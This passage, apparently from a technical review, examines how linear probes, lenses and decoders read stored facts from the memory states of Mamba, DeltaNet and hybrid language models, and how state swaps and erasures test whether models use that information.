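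The combined readout, which scales the two lens outputs to the same length and adds them, did better than either output alone on five of the six tasks, so the state and the residual stream each made some words readable that the other did not. Results were similar for the other pure Mamba models, with the state beating the residual stream on five tasks in Mamba-1 and on four or five in the two versions of Mamba-3. These counts use whichever version of the state lens did better on each task, which slightly favours the state.

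These scores use the best layer for each word, so they contain no information about depth. Wang and Reid examined depth separately and found that in all three generations of Mamba, the state's readout peaked in earlier layers than the residual stream's on multi-step questions, multilingual tasks and arithmetic. On typo correction, the residual stream often peaked first. In the middle half of Mamba-2's layers, the state still did better on all six tasks, so its advantage didn't come only from the layers at either end. The state's multilingual score hardly changed there, at 0.601, while the residual stream's fell to 0.276.

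An earlier peak in the state makes sense for a recurrent model because a middle layer can hold a word for later tokens while the residual stream carries the information used for the current token. The word may return to the residual stream only in a higher layer, when a query retrieves it. The "Seattle" example follows this pattern.

Part of the difference could also come from the lens, which uses one average for all texts. Wang and Reid calculated the residual stream's sensitivities separately for 200 text passages. The average cosine between passages was 0.03 in the first layer, 0.16 in the middle and 0.54 near the top. Because the sensitivities vary so much between passages in the early layers, their average probably fits any one passage badly there, which would shift the residual stream's peak towards the later layers. A probe trained separately for each layer avoids this problem but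 needs labelled examples.

### Attention layers dominate the profile of a hybrid

In a hybrid model, a fact can reach the residual stream from a recurrent state or from an attention layer's cache. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* (2026) studies the difference by training 340-million-parameter hybrids with attention layers at different depths, along with comparison models that use only full attention or only linear attention. It probes the residual stream at every layer and token position to map where the answer can be decoded.

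The position of a hybrid's attention layers determined whether it could recall a fact from the prompt, but had little effect on its scores on standard language-modelling tests. At the token where the model must answer, the answer became much easier to decode at a particular layer, but only in full-attention models and in hybrids that could recall the fact. In full-attention models, probes could not decode the answer from the residual stream between the fact and the question, but could again when the model looked it up. Whether this also happened in a hybrid depended on the position of its attention layer. The researchers traced the sharp rise in decodability at the answer token to a few attention heads, both in their own models and in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-Hybrid.

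Qiao and colleagues found similar jumps at the last token of the question in models with 18 layers and about 217 million parameters. Each prompt had about 16,000 tokens, mostly a repeated passage, and contained one of eight numbers, so chance is 12.5%. One model used full attention in every layer. The six hybrids alternated full-attention layers with either recurrent layers or layers limited to a window of recent tokens. Layers are numbered from 0 to 17, and the hybrids' odd-numbered layers use full attention.

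| Layers alternating with full attention | Largest gain from one layer to the next | Highest accuracy | Accuracy in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full attention throughout) | 47.7% to 95.3%, at layer 10 | 95.3%, layer 10 | 74.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.1% to 74.4%, at layer 9 | 77.5%, layer 13 | 55.6% |
| Lightning Attention (fixed decay) | 23.0% to 67.0%, at layer 9 | 89.1%, layer 11 | 63.4% |
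| Mamba-2 | 15.1% to 61.7%, at layer 11 | 78.2%, layer 13 | 35.8% |
| Window of 128 tokens | 33.1% to 76.6%, at layer 9 | 85.0%, layer 13 | 67.7% |
| Window of 512 tokens | 28.3% to 86.2%, at layer 9 | 87.3%, layer 11 | 60.0% |
| Window of 2,048 tokens | 32.6% to 69.0%, at layer 9 | 72.8%, layer 11 | 45.5% |

In every hybrid, both the largest gain and the highest accuracy came at a full-attention layer. The windowed hybrids have no recurrent state, yet their profiles look much like those of the recurrent hybrids. A middle-layer peak in a hybrid is therefore evidence of where attention retrieves the number, but little evidence of which recurrent layers store anything.

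The recurrent layers may still have carried a little information about the number. In the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, the probe scored 19.9% after layer 0, before any attention layer had run, so only the recurrent state could have brought the number to the last token. With 2,000 test prompts, that score is about ten standard errors above chance. The Mamba-2 and Lightning hybrids scored 12.1% at the same layer, which is chance. This difference is plausible because repeated filler is the easiest kind of distractor for the delta rule, but the Gated DeltaNet score may come mostly from prompts where the number happened to be near the end. To keep the models equal in size, Qiao and colleagues also gave their Mamba-2 layers 16-dimensional keys, compared with 128 dimensions in the 8-billion-parameter model, and removed the short convolution, so a full-sized recurrent layer might retain more.

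All seven profiles decline towards the last layer. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the later layers mix the retrieved number into more abstract representations. Another possible explanation is that the eight numbers run from 31415920 to 31415927 and differ only in their last digit, so the next token is the same for all of them unless the tokeniser treats the whole number as one token. Predicting that shared token wouldn't require the last layers to keep the difference between the numbers easy to read at that point.

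Both of these studies probe the vector for one token, so neither measures what the recurrent state holds.

### The profile changes with the task

Jiang found that descriptions of where an architecture stores information, such as Mamba "stores things late" or a Transformer "stores things early", don't carry over from one task to another. Jiang trained small four-layer models and probed the residual stream for a quantity that the model had to update at every token. In the parity task, this is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the bracket task, it is the number of open brackets. The scores below are averages over four training runs, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

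| Task | Model | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Open brackets | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open brackets | LSTM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open brackets | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

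On parity, the Transformer's score rises gradually across the layers, while the LSTM's stays low until the last one. On brackets, the Transformer's score is almost perfect in the first layer, and the recurrent models reach that level one layer later. First-layer scores depend far more on the task than on the architecture. Mamba scores 0.11 on parity and 0.81 on brackets in that layer, while the gap between Mamba and the Transformer is at most 0.18 on either task.

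The same architecture trained on the same task can produce different layer profiles from run to run. In four runs of a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, probes decoded parity perfectly from the first layer in one run but scored only 0.21 to 0.25 there in the other three, so the average of 0.43 does not represent any of the runs.

Jiang also changed only what the models learned to predict. Two groups of models read the same strings, which contained two types of bracket. One group predicted the type of the innermost open bracket, and the other predicted how many brackets were open. Jiang probed both groups for the bracket type, using strings where neither the bracket counts nor the last four tokens revealed the answer. Chance accuracy was 50%. In Mamba's third layer, the probe was right 80.4% of the time in the first group and 50.3% in the second. The Transformer's scores were 96.1% and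 54.3%. In larger pretrained models, however, the difference disappeared when Jiang compared the groups at equal task accuracy, so it may partly reflect how far training had progressed.

Some differences between architectures persist within a task. On bracket counts in real Python code, a Transformer with 160 million parameters came within one point of its best score 55% of the way up its layers, while a Mamba of similar size reached that point 83% of the way up. The order was the same in models with 1.4 billion parameters. But Jiang could not derive a rule from the overall pattern that predicts the profile of a new task. The profile for professions in Mamba-2 therefore can't be used to predict the profile for phone numbers in the same model, let alone the profile for professions in DeltaNet.

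### What a peak in one layer can mean

Suppose a probe scores 40% on layer 30 and 15% on layer 12 after 512 tokens of distractor text. There are three likely explanations. Layer 30 may have written the profession into its state when the model read "architect". A lower layer may have stored the profession, then read it out during the canal passage and passed it up through the residual stream to layer 30, which stored a copy. Or layer 12 may hold the profession just as well, but in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read.

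Only the last of these could explain the improvement across layers in Alain and Bengio's image classifier. But in a recurrent model, layer 30 can still hold a profession it stored 512 tokens earlier, even if every lower layer has since lost it.

Reading the states directly after the fact helps distinguish writing from copying. If layer 30 already scores well at distance 0, it wrote Nora Field's profession at once. If it is at chance there and reaches 40% later, it probably copied the profession from a lower layer, because the canal passage contains no information about it. A change in how the layer encodes the profession could also produce this rise, so the researcher should check the distance-0 state with the key lookup as well. Yarden and colleagues' pooled scores can't distinguish these cases, but separate scores for each distance in the same experiment could.

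A good probe score at distance 0 doesn't rule out later copying, since lower layers could refresh a fading entry. To test this at layer 30, a researcher could run two prompts that differ only in the profession, "architect" in one and "lawyer" in the other. Directly after the profession, the researcher replaces the states and convolution buffers of the layers below 30 in the architect run with those from the lawyer run, then runs the model on the canal passage. The text is fixed, so the layers above 30 can't affect layer 30. If layer 30's probe still gives "architect" at the end of the passage, the layer kept its own entry. If it gives "lawyer", the profession came from the lower layers. The mixture of states is unusual for the model, so a control should make the same replacement between two runs that have the same profession but different names.

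The researcher can test whether layer 12 is merely harder to read by repeating the comparison with the key lookup. If layer 12 then matches layer 30, the original peak reflected the format of the stored fact rather than its location. Doubling the number of training prompts also helps, because a gap that narrows with more data is at least partly due to a limit of the probe. The key lookup is worth trying on the early layers in Yarden and colleagues' unmarked prompts, because those layers may store the whole list without marking the requested entry.

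## What probes find as distance grows

The profession study measures probe accuracy in every layer at eight distances, from 0 to 2,048 tokens. Most published evidence on how distance affects large recurrent models comes from other methods. Some studies read the memory with an untrained lens or a trained decoder. Others score the model's answers, which can be wrong even when the state still holds the fact.

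*SHARP* (2026) reports direct probe scores from much smaller recurrent networks, with 100 hidden units, each trained on one of three kinds of simulated sequence. The researchers fitted linear probes to reconstruct inputs from a growing number of steps back. Memory generally carried over better from harder sequences to easier ones than the reverse. How probe scores change with distance therefore depends on what the network reads, and a curve measured on repeated filler may not hold for prose.

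### Words that stay readable in the state

Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, not a trained probe, to trace single words in the memory. In the Space Needle prompt described earlier, "Seattle" remains the top-ranked word in the state of block 28, out of 64, while it disappears from the residual stream for three words. This shows that the two readings can differ, but such a short gap is little evidence about what happens over hundreds of tokens.

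The emerald question is the counterexample, since "May" becomes readable in the residual stream but not in the state, but the model correctly answers that the month is number 5. Perhaps the state holds the month in a form the lens doesn't detect, or the model works out the month only when the answer requires it.

Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words, separated by commas, with an instruction to remember them. No recall question followed, so these results contain no answers either. At each comma, the researchers counted how many of the words read so far they could find in the state, and averaged the counts over the last quarter of the list:

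| Model and layers read | Words in the lens's top five | Words found by pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, a sparse subset of layers | 0.3 | – |
| Mamba-1, 63 layers | 7.5 | 18.7 |
| Mamba-2, 23 layers | 3.1 | 10.1 |
| Mamba-2, 63 layers | 6.7 | 18.6 |

The top-five count includes a word only if it ranks above nearly the whole vocabulary in at least one layer. Suppose a state contains a strong trace of "Norway" and a weaker one of "Lima". Words similar to "Norway", such as "Oslo" and "Norwegian", may take the remaining places, and "Lima" would then count as lost.

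*Pursuit* breaks the lens's output into a sum of word directions. It picks the best match, removes that word's share of the output and searches what is left. Once "Norway" is removed, "Oslo" has little left to match, so "Lima" can be found. The method picks up to 25 words and accepts any positive weight, so its count is generous. The top-five count is strict, and neither count measures everything the model has stored.

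A word enters the top-five count if any layer shows it, so reading more layers can raise that count but never lower it. In Mamba-2, reading 2.7 times as many layers roughly doubled both counts, so different layers reveal different words. Wang and Reid had earlier seen an apparent trend across Mamba generations, but it disappeared when they read the same number of layers in each model.

The saved top-five results contain only totals, so they don't show how far back these words go. The seven or so words could be the latest seven. For one list that a Mamba-3 model read, the totals after 20, 40, 60 and 80 words were 6, 6, 5 and 9, about what a memory of only the most recent words would give. Each word takes at least two tokens with its comma, so the counts guarantee only that seven different words reach back at least 13 tokens, and 18 words at least 35.

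They also need a baseline. That Mamba-3 list contained 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. A model predicting another city may rank well-known cities highly whether or not they appeared in its input. Counting words from a second list with the same categories that was not in the input would measure this effect.

### Reconstructing whole passages

Hossain and colleagues reconstructed text with a trained decoder, so their results are closer to probe scores than to the model's answers. They measured how much of the original text the decoder reproduced, on a scale where 100 is perfect. For the 130-million-parameter Mamba, the score was 98.6 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. Longer passages contain more to store as well as older tokens, so the decline doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

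The loss depends on what the model writes into its state and what the decoder can recover from it, not on a lack of space. The state has 24 layers of 1,536 by 16 numbers, or 589,824 in all, while 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 take at most 4,000 bits.

Besides numbers, the decoder often left out the names of organisations, missing 35.8% of them with the smallest model and 12.3% with the 1.4-billion-parameter one. The kind of text also made a large difference at 256 tokens, again for the smallest model:

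| Text | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| Tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random number tokens | 0.5 |

At 4 tokens, the mathematics problems and both sets of tweets scored above 99, so the differences emerged only in longer passages. Hossain and colleagues connect these differences to the training data. In a sample of it, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, whereas each distinct determiner (a word such as "the") occurred about 16,000 times. The decoder omitted determiners less than any other kind of word.

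Rare words may be harder for Mamba to store, but they are also harder for a decoder to guess. This is clearest with random numbers. A decoder trained on ordinary text has rarely had to produce them in sequence, so a score near zero may mostly reflect the decoder's failure. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors can look like memory loss, and argue that their method reproduces earlier findings about Mamba. That is better evidence for the general decline in memory with length than for their ranking of which content Mamba remembers best. Training a probe on random numbers, with every number equally common, would remove the decoder's advantage on predictable words.

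In another test, the passage was a single token repeated up to 256 times. The decoder produced the right token in at least 92% of cases, but with 8 or more repetitions it typically kept repeating the token until it reached the limit of 300. Evidently, a word can be easy to recover from a state even when the number of times it occurred is not.

### Early and late items in the model's answers

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, tested memory only through the model's answers. They gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara", followed by the start of one of them, and checked whether the model completed it correctly. Accuracy was highest for statements at the beginning (*primacy*) and end (*recency*) of the list, and lower in the middle. They tested each position with only 50 lists, so the standard error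 is up to 7 percentage points, but the same U-shape appeared at different list lengths.

To explain primacy, the researchers looked for channels whose memory decays slowly. They multiplied each channel's gates from the second token to the end of the list, which gives the share of the earliest content that survives. They counted a channel as slow-decaying if this share was at least 0.7 for more than 70% of its stored numbers. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

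The threshold becomes stricter as the list grows. If each statement takes four tokens, a list of 8 statements requires an average gate of about 0.989, and a list of 128 requires 0.9993. A channel can qualify on a short list and fail on a long one without forgetting any faster. A high average gate also doesn't prove that a channel stored anything, because a Mamba channel that erases very little also writes very little.

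To test whether the model uses these slow channels, Airlangga and colleagues set their gates to zero at the first statement, in the three layers that had the most of them. This wipes whatever the channels held at that moment. Recall of the first statement fell sharply, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. Recall of the first statement therefore depends on information in the slow channels. The model writes the later statements to memory after the wipe, so recalling them correctly would be weak evidence about how specialised the channels are.

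Inserting random tokens between the list and the question lowered accuracy at every position, but most for the latest statements. By the decay formula, extra text shrinks everything a channel already holds by the same factor, so fading within one channel cannot explain this difference. The latest statements were likely still present in both fast-forgetting and slow-forgetting channels, and the random tokens cleared the fast ones, which had already lost the early statements. High recall of recent items with no intervening text is therefore a poor guide to how long a model will keep them.

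The shape of the curve also varies with the test, so the U-shape is not a fixed property of Mamba's memory. Statements in the middle did worse when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied. When Bajaj and colleagues gave random-token prompts to a related Falcon-Mamba model, only early items had an advantage.

Older recurrent models also favour early items. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, gave models a list of nouns, then 26 to 435 tokens of a story, then a second list. They measured how much less surprising the nouns were the second time, which reflects the model's predictions and is not a probe score. In a three-layer LSTM, surprise fell only for the first nouns in the list and only after short stories. Repeating the nouns in a different order did not change this reduction. In GPT-2, a Transformer,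 the reduction depended on the order of the nouns but hardly on the length of the story.

### Testing a probe at distances where it was not trained

Fitting a new probe at every distance shows where the profession is decodable, but not whether it is stored in the same form at each distance. To test this, the researcher freezes each probe and runs it on the held-out prompts' states at all the other distances. The accuracies form a square table called the *temporal generalisation matrix*, which Giulianelli and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience. The accuracies below are invented for illustration.

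| Probe trained at | Tested at 32 tokens | Tested at 256 | Tested at 1,024 | Tested at 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 70% | 64% | 9% | 5% |
| 256 tokens | 63% | 66% | 11% | 5% |
| 1,024 tokens | 8% | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 2,048 tokens | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The diagonal, which falls from 70% to 5%, is the usual distance curve. Probes trained at 32 and 256 tokens work almost equally well at either distance, so the layer uses a stable code over that range. At 1,024 tokens the old probes nearly fail but a refitted one reaches 40%, so the profession is still stored in a form that the old probes can't read. At 2,048 tokens even the refitted probe is at chance, so the fact is either gone or too faint for this method to detect. A researcher with only the 32-token probe would see 70%, 64%, 9% and 5%, and would conclude that the layer loses the fact much earlier than it does.

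An off-diagonal failure can have simpler causes than a change in how the network encodes the fact. Suppose a probe gives architects a score of +1 and lawyers −1 at 32 tokens, and chooses "architect" for any positive score. By 1,024 tokens the signal has faded to ±0.4, and the accumulated text adds 0.6 to every score. Architects now score 1.0 and lawyers 0.2, so the probe classifies everyone as an architect. Subtracting the average score of 0.6 gives +0.4 and −0.4, and the probe classifies both groups correctly again. Researchers should therefore centre the states separately at each distance before testing a frozen probe. Centring requires no labels.

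New text can also add variation in directions that the old probe never learned to ignore. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, a study of human brain activity, states that a failure to generalise over time indicates a different format only if the noise is stable. That is a strong assumption for a recurrent state, which mixes in new content at every token.

The update equations predict when the code should change. In a single Mamba-2 head, later gates shrink the original entry but don't change its direction, so its code is stable. The pattern over a whole layer can still change because some heads forget faster than others, and a probe that relied on the fast ones will fail. Mamba-1 has a separate decay for each stored number, so the pattern can change even within one channel. The delta rule removes the parts of the old entry whose keys overlap with later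 ones, which also changes its direction. If the code within one Mamba-2 head seems to change after centring, either the noise has changed or later tokens have added information about the profession.

In Giulianelli and colleagues' matrix for the LSTM's memory cell, the probe trained four words after the subject, one word after the distracting noun, did best over all positions. In sentences where the model later ranked the wrong verb higher, probe accuracy fell below chance at the two positions after the distracting noun. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the state no longer contained any information about grammatical number. But accuracy below chance suggests that the probes were reading the number of the distracting noun, as Lakretz and colleagues' classifier did.

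Part of a memory code can stay the same even when decoders transfer poorly. In *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing*, two monkeys remembered a target's location while a distractor appeared elsewhere. The distractor changed the code in a population of 256 neurons, so decoders transferred poorly across it, but the researchers found a subspace in which the memory looked the same before and after the distractor.

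One way to search for such a subspace in a recurrent state is to train one probe on all distances together, as Yarden and colleagues did. But a probe with a million inputs could succeed even if the way the fact is stored changes with distance. If the profession is stored in one set of numbers at 32 tokens and another at 1,024, a linear probe can put weights on both. A better test is to leave out one distance, such as 256 tokens, train on the others, and check whether the probe also works at the omitted distance.

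Another option is to translate states between distances without using labels. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies this idea to a model whose internal representations drift as training continues. The old probes lost accuracy, but a linear map with a constant term, fitted to pairs of activations from before and after the drift, restored it in all nine cases. In another of the paper's experiments, newly trained probes also failed, which indicated that the information was gone. In the profession study, the researcher could pair each prompt's state at 1,024 tokens with its state at 32, fit a map from the later state to the earlier one, and apply the old probe to the output.

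Frozen probes are sensitive even to layout. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), probes on randomly initialised networks scored between 20.6% and 28.9% on new numbered text, but only 11.1% to 12.2% on the same text without the numbers. Removing the numbers also shortened the text, which changed the distances. According to the paper, such a failure doesn't establish that the information is missing.

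### How many bits a score guarantees

Accuracy depends on the number of possible answers, which makes scores for different facts hard to compare. *Fano's inequality* converts accuracy into a minimum amount of information. Let $M$ be the number of equally common professions and $e$ the probe's error rate. Someone who knows the probe's prediction is still uncertain about two things: whether it is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other $M-1$ professions is correct. Resolving the first takes at most $h(e)$ bits on average, where

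$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

and resolving the second takes at most $\log_2(M-1)$ bits in a fraction $e$ of the prompts. Before the prediction, the uncertainty was $\log_2 M$ bits. The information $I$ that the state holds about the profession is therefore at least

$$I \ge \log_2 M - h(e) - e\log_2(M-1)$$

which is the single-symbol case of a theorem in *An Extended Fano's Inequality for the Finite Blocklength Coding* (2013). The bound applies to the state as well as the prediction because the probe computes its prediction from the state alone. A prediction can't carry more information than the observation behind it, as *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) sets out.

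For 20 professions and 50% accuracy, the bound is 4.32 − 1 − 0.5 × 4.25, or about 1.2 bits out of 4.3. Other accuracies give:

| Accuracy on 20 professions | Information guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 5% (chance) | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.03 bits |
| 20% | 0.20 bits |
| 30% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1.20 bits |
| 80% | 2.75 bits |
| 95% | 3.82 bits |

Higher accuracy can imply a smaller minimum amount of information when converted to bits. Giulianelli and colleagues' best probe of grammatical number averaged 91% accuracy. If singular and plural were equally common, that implies at least 0.56 bits, less than half the minimum implied by 50% accuracy on professions.

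The bound holds for the true accuracy, so careful researchers compute it from the lower end of the confidence interval. For a score of 30% on 3,000 test prompts, the lower end is 28.4%, which reduces the bound from 0.47 to 0.42 bits. Bounds from different layers can't be added together, because two layers may hold the same information.

*Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states the inequality as an exact maximum of the remaining uncertainty, so no better formula can guarantee more information from the same accuracy. The maximum occurs when the wrong predictions are spread evenly over the other professions, which rarely happens in practice. Suppose the 20 professions form four groups of five, such as medical and legal ones, and the state keeps only the group. A probe that guesses within the right group is correct 20% of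 the time. That accuracy guarantees only 0.20 bits, but the state holds 2 bits because it identifies one of four groups.

A table of true against predicted professions would reveal those 2 bits. With 400 cells and 3,000 prompts, chance alone adds about 0.09 bits to the estimated information, and shuffling the labels measures this excess. No such estimate puts an upper limit on the information in the state, so a probe that performs at chance does not show that the state holds zero bits.

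### Rival readings of a lasting score

If the probe still scores 30% after 1,024 tokens and passes all the controls, the state carries information about the profession over that distance. This result doesn't show exactly what the state holds or how the information got there.

The state may have kept the word's category, such as "something medical", but lost the exact word, "nurse". To test this, the researcher restricts the probe's choices to the five professions in the correct group. Chance is then 20%, and a higher score means the state distinguishes individual professions. Repeating the test at each distance would show whether the exact word disappears before its category.

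Armeni and colleagues conclude that their LSTM kept a "semantic gist" of the nouns, partly because its memory improved when a list came from one category, such as birds. But the new nouns they used for comparison came from a different category, so a model that remembered only "birds" would predict the repeated list better than the new one. Using new nouns from the same category would show how much the model remembered about the particular words.

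Two tests check whether the state stores the pairing of key and value or only the value. One is the earlier control with a second person's profession. The other, for the key lookup, uses pairs of prompts that contain the same two names and the same two professions, but with the professions swapped. For each prompt, the lookup has to choose which profession belongs to Nora. A memory of the professions alone gives 50% accuracy. The order of the two people should vary at random, or the lookup could succeed even if the state stored only which profession came first. As before, the lookup needs a check that Nora's key doesn't itself reveal the answer.

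Bajaj and colleagues ran a similar test on models' output probabilities. Each prompt contained five three-token episodes, separated by 200 random tokens. Each episode consisted of its own cue, a middle token shared by all five, and its own target. The prompt ended with one of the cues and the shared token. A model that stored the five targets but not their cues would not favour the correct target. Most of the Transformers favoured it at most positions. A small Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, especially for episodes near the end, and the wrong targets often showed smaller peaks. Because the test measured only output probabilities, the pairing may have been lost in either storage or retrieval.

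The Seattle trace could have come from a layer that stored the profession once and kept it untouched, or from one that rewrote it repeatedly. Researchers can test this by swapping the lower layers' states between two runs. In a matrix memory, they can also separate the two sources exactly, because the state is a sum of each token's contribution once the gates and keys are fixed. The researcher saves the layer's gates, keys and values, then reruns only that layer's update with the opening line's writes set to zero. What remains at 1,024 tokens comes entirely from the passage. If a new probe on this remainder is at chance, there is no evidence that the layer received the profession again. If it does as well as a probe on the whole state, later writes are enough to explain the score. The same calculation works for the delta rule, whose update is also linear once the keys and gates are fixed.

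If a score barely falls with distance, that might be because the fact entered at the start of the text, when the state was fairly empty. Airlangga and colleagues found a hint of this when they filled the starting state of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1. Recall improved mainly for statements in the middle of the list, which flattened the U-shaped recall curve. The result is suggestive at best, because they changed one layer at a time and random numbers poorly imitate a state left by real text.

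The direct test repeats the earlier comparison of positions with 1,000 tokens of prose before the fact and the same 1,024 tokens after it. Both versions need a new probe because the earlier prose changes the average state. If accuracy falls from 30% to 10%, the original curve describes only facts at the start of a text, and the researcher can't use it to predict how long the model keeps a fact from the middle. The probe's accuracy directly after the profession then helps to show whether the layer stored the fact less clearly because the state already held other information, or lost it faster afterwards.

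## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

In experiments, small recurrent models have sometimes given wrong answers about a fact, such as a person's profession, that their memory still held after a thousand tokens of unrelated text. They have also answered correctly when a probe could recover almost nothing from their memory. A probe score alone is therefore weak evidence about how a model reaches its answers. Stronger evidence comes from changing something inside the model and checking whether the answer changes.

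### Stored pairs that the model fails to retrieve

Aquino-Michaels trained single-layer mLSTM models with about 78,000 parameters on a recall task. Each sequence has 512 tokens. About 80% are noise, and the rest include pairs of random keys and values. When a key appears again, the model has to output its value. Accuracy stays near 3%, the chance level, for hundreds or thousands of steps, then either jumps above 90% or remains near chance until training ends. Modifying the readout to even out the strengths of the different directions in the memory matrix made a jump more likely.

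To see what the memories held, Aquino-Michaels applied the key lookup to 32 trained models at the moment of the question. The scores come from new sequences:

| Models | Model's own accuracy | Probe with the right key | Probe with another pair's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 failed, standard readout | about 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| 7 failed, modified readout | about 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 successful, standard readout | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
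| 9 successful, modified readout | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

Aquino-Michaels concludes that the failed models had learned to store many pairs but not to retrieve them. Results from training with different rules for writing to memory fit this explanation. The delta rule kept the memory matrix much more varied, but only 2 of 16 runs succeeded with it, compared with 3 of 16 without it.

A direct test would be to give a failed model the right query and see whether it answers correctly. Aquino-Michaels tried this by replacing the model's query with the stored key, but in successful models the replacement lowered accuracy from 93–97% to 19–40%. Because it disrupts even models that retrieve well, we can't use it to tell whether a failed model lacks only the right query. Any intervention needs this kind of check on a case where the correct outcome is known.

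The main doubt about the 52% is still that the stored key may itself contain the value. This is more serious for the failed models because, while their accuracy was at chance, most of their memory's content lay in only two or three directions, which could make the memories of different sequences similar. A probe on the key alone would settle this. Even if the result holds, it comes from one very small design and one artificial task.

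A similar gap exists in much larger models, though these are Transformers and have no recurrent state. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models read a list of letters and had to mark each one that matched the letter *N* places earlier. The difficult cases were *lures*, letters that matched one at a nearby but wrong distance. For *N* = 2, the models' outputs separated true matches from lures with a median area under the curve of 0.63. A linear probe on the residual stream reached 1.00 and correctly classified 95% of the lures that the models had marked as matches.

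Gong then removed half the information about the identity of every letter except the one the model had to compare. This made the models better at telling matches from non-matches in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *N*, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The information needed for the right answer was present, but information about other letters interfered with the decision. A recurrent model could likewise look up the right fact and still answer wrongly because of interference from other information.

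### A memory that the model needs but the probe cannot read

Larson's DeltaNet gives the opposite result. The model has two layers, each with a memory of 64 by 64 numbers. Each sequence arranges 32 tokens in a random cycle, where every token is a key and the next token is its value. The model is given one token and must predict the next. Scoring considers only these 32 tokens, so chance accuracy is 3.1%. Three training runs averaged 99.95%.

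Adding filler between the pairs and the question did not lower scores. Every run stayed above 99.8% with up to 1,798 tokens before the question, and each run scored the same at all three lengths Larson tested. The filler was repeated tokens, which are easy for a delta-rule memory without a decay gate to handle, so the result is good evidence that the memory retains the pairs, but not that it would retain them through varied text.

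Larson also set one layer's memory to zero after the pairs and before the question:

| Training run | Accuracy after erasing the first layer's memory | Accuracy after erasing the second layer's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.39% | 99.95% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 99.49% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 99.90% |

Recall depends almost entirely on the first layer's memory. Yet the ridge probe on that memory, multiplied by the layer's query, recovered the target vectors with an average cosine of only 0.118, compared with 0.112 for a probe fitted to shuffled targets. The best score, 0.167, came from the second layer's memory, which recall hardly depends on, so the probe scores would have identified the wrong memory as the important one.

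The model itself gets the answer from the first memory, so that memory is readable even though the probe fails on it. The probe came from a separately trained model, so the table and the probe scores do not describe exactly the same network.

Two of the accuracies after erasure are far below the roughly 3% that a model would get if it had lost the pairs and guessed among the 32 tokens. The model may be repeating the token named in the question, which is always among the candidates but never the right answer, because no token in the cycle follows itself. Erasing a memory can therefore push a model towards a particular wrong answer, so the researcher should examine the answers as well as the accuracy.

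### Swapping states between matched prompts

Erasing a state removes everything in it. If a researcher erases layer 20's state after the canal passage and the model no longer gives Nora Field's profession, the layer may have held the profession or something else the model needs, such as the fact that the text began with a list of people.

Swapping states between an architect run and a lawyer run, as in the earlier test for copying between layers, is a more specific test. Just before the question, the researcher replaces layer 20's state in the architect run with layer 20's state from the lawyer run. If the model then answers "lawyer", the information that decided the answer came from that state, since damage alone would rarely produce that answer.

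Swaps can also have partial effects. Let $\ell$ be the model's score for "lawyer" minus its score for "architect". The share of the difference between the two runs that the swap transfers is

$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{swapped}} - \ell_{\text{architect}}}{\ell_{\text{lawyer}} - \ell_{\text{architect}}}$$

If $\ell$ is −4 in the architect run, +4 in the lawyer run and +2 after the swap, then *r* is 6/8, or 0.75.

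Jiang used a measure of this kind on the residual stream of a 130-million-parameter Mamba that had learned to track parity or open brackets. Swapping the stream after the second-to-last layer, at one position, transferred 97.5% of the difference on parity and 98.4% on brackets. Swapping it after the last layer transferred 100%, which was certain in advance because the model computes its output from that vector alone. Jiang therefore used that result only to check the procedure.

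Swapping the states and convolution buffers of every layer in a recurrent model is just as uninformative. They are the model's only record of the prompt, so the swap must produce the other run's answer. The informative swaps involve only one layer or a small group of layers.

A swap in one layer may have no effect because other layers also hold the profession. The researcher can test this by replacing the states of every layer except layer 20. If the model still answers "architect", layer 20's copy is sufficient but not necessary. In a hybrid model, the attention cache may also supply the answer, so the researcher has to swap the cache entries too.

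Swaps require prompts that the model answers correctly, because otherwise there is no correct answer to transfer. In the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2, each swap also replaces about a million numbers, so swaps can't show that the model relies on the particular pattern the probe reads.

### Copying the gates

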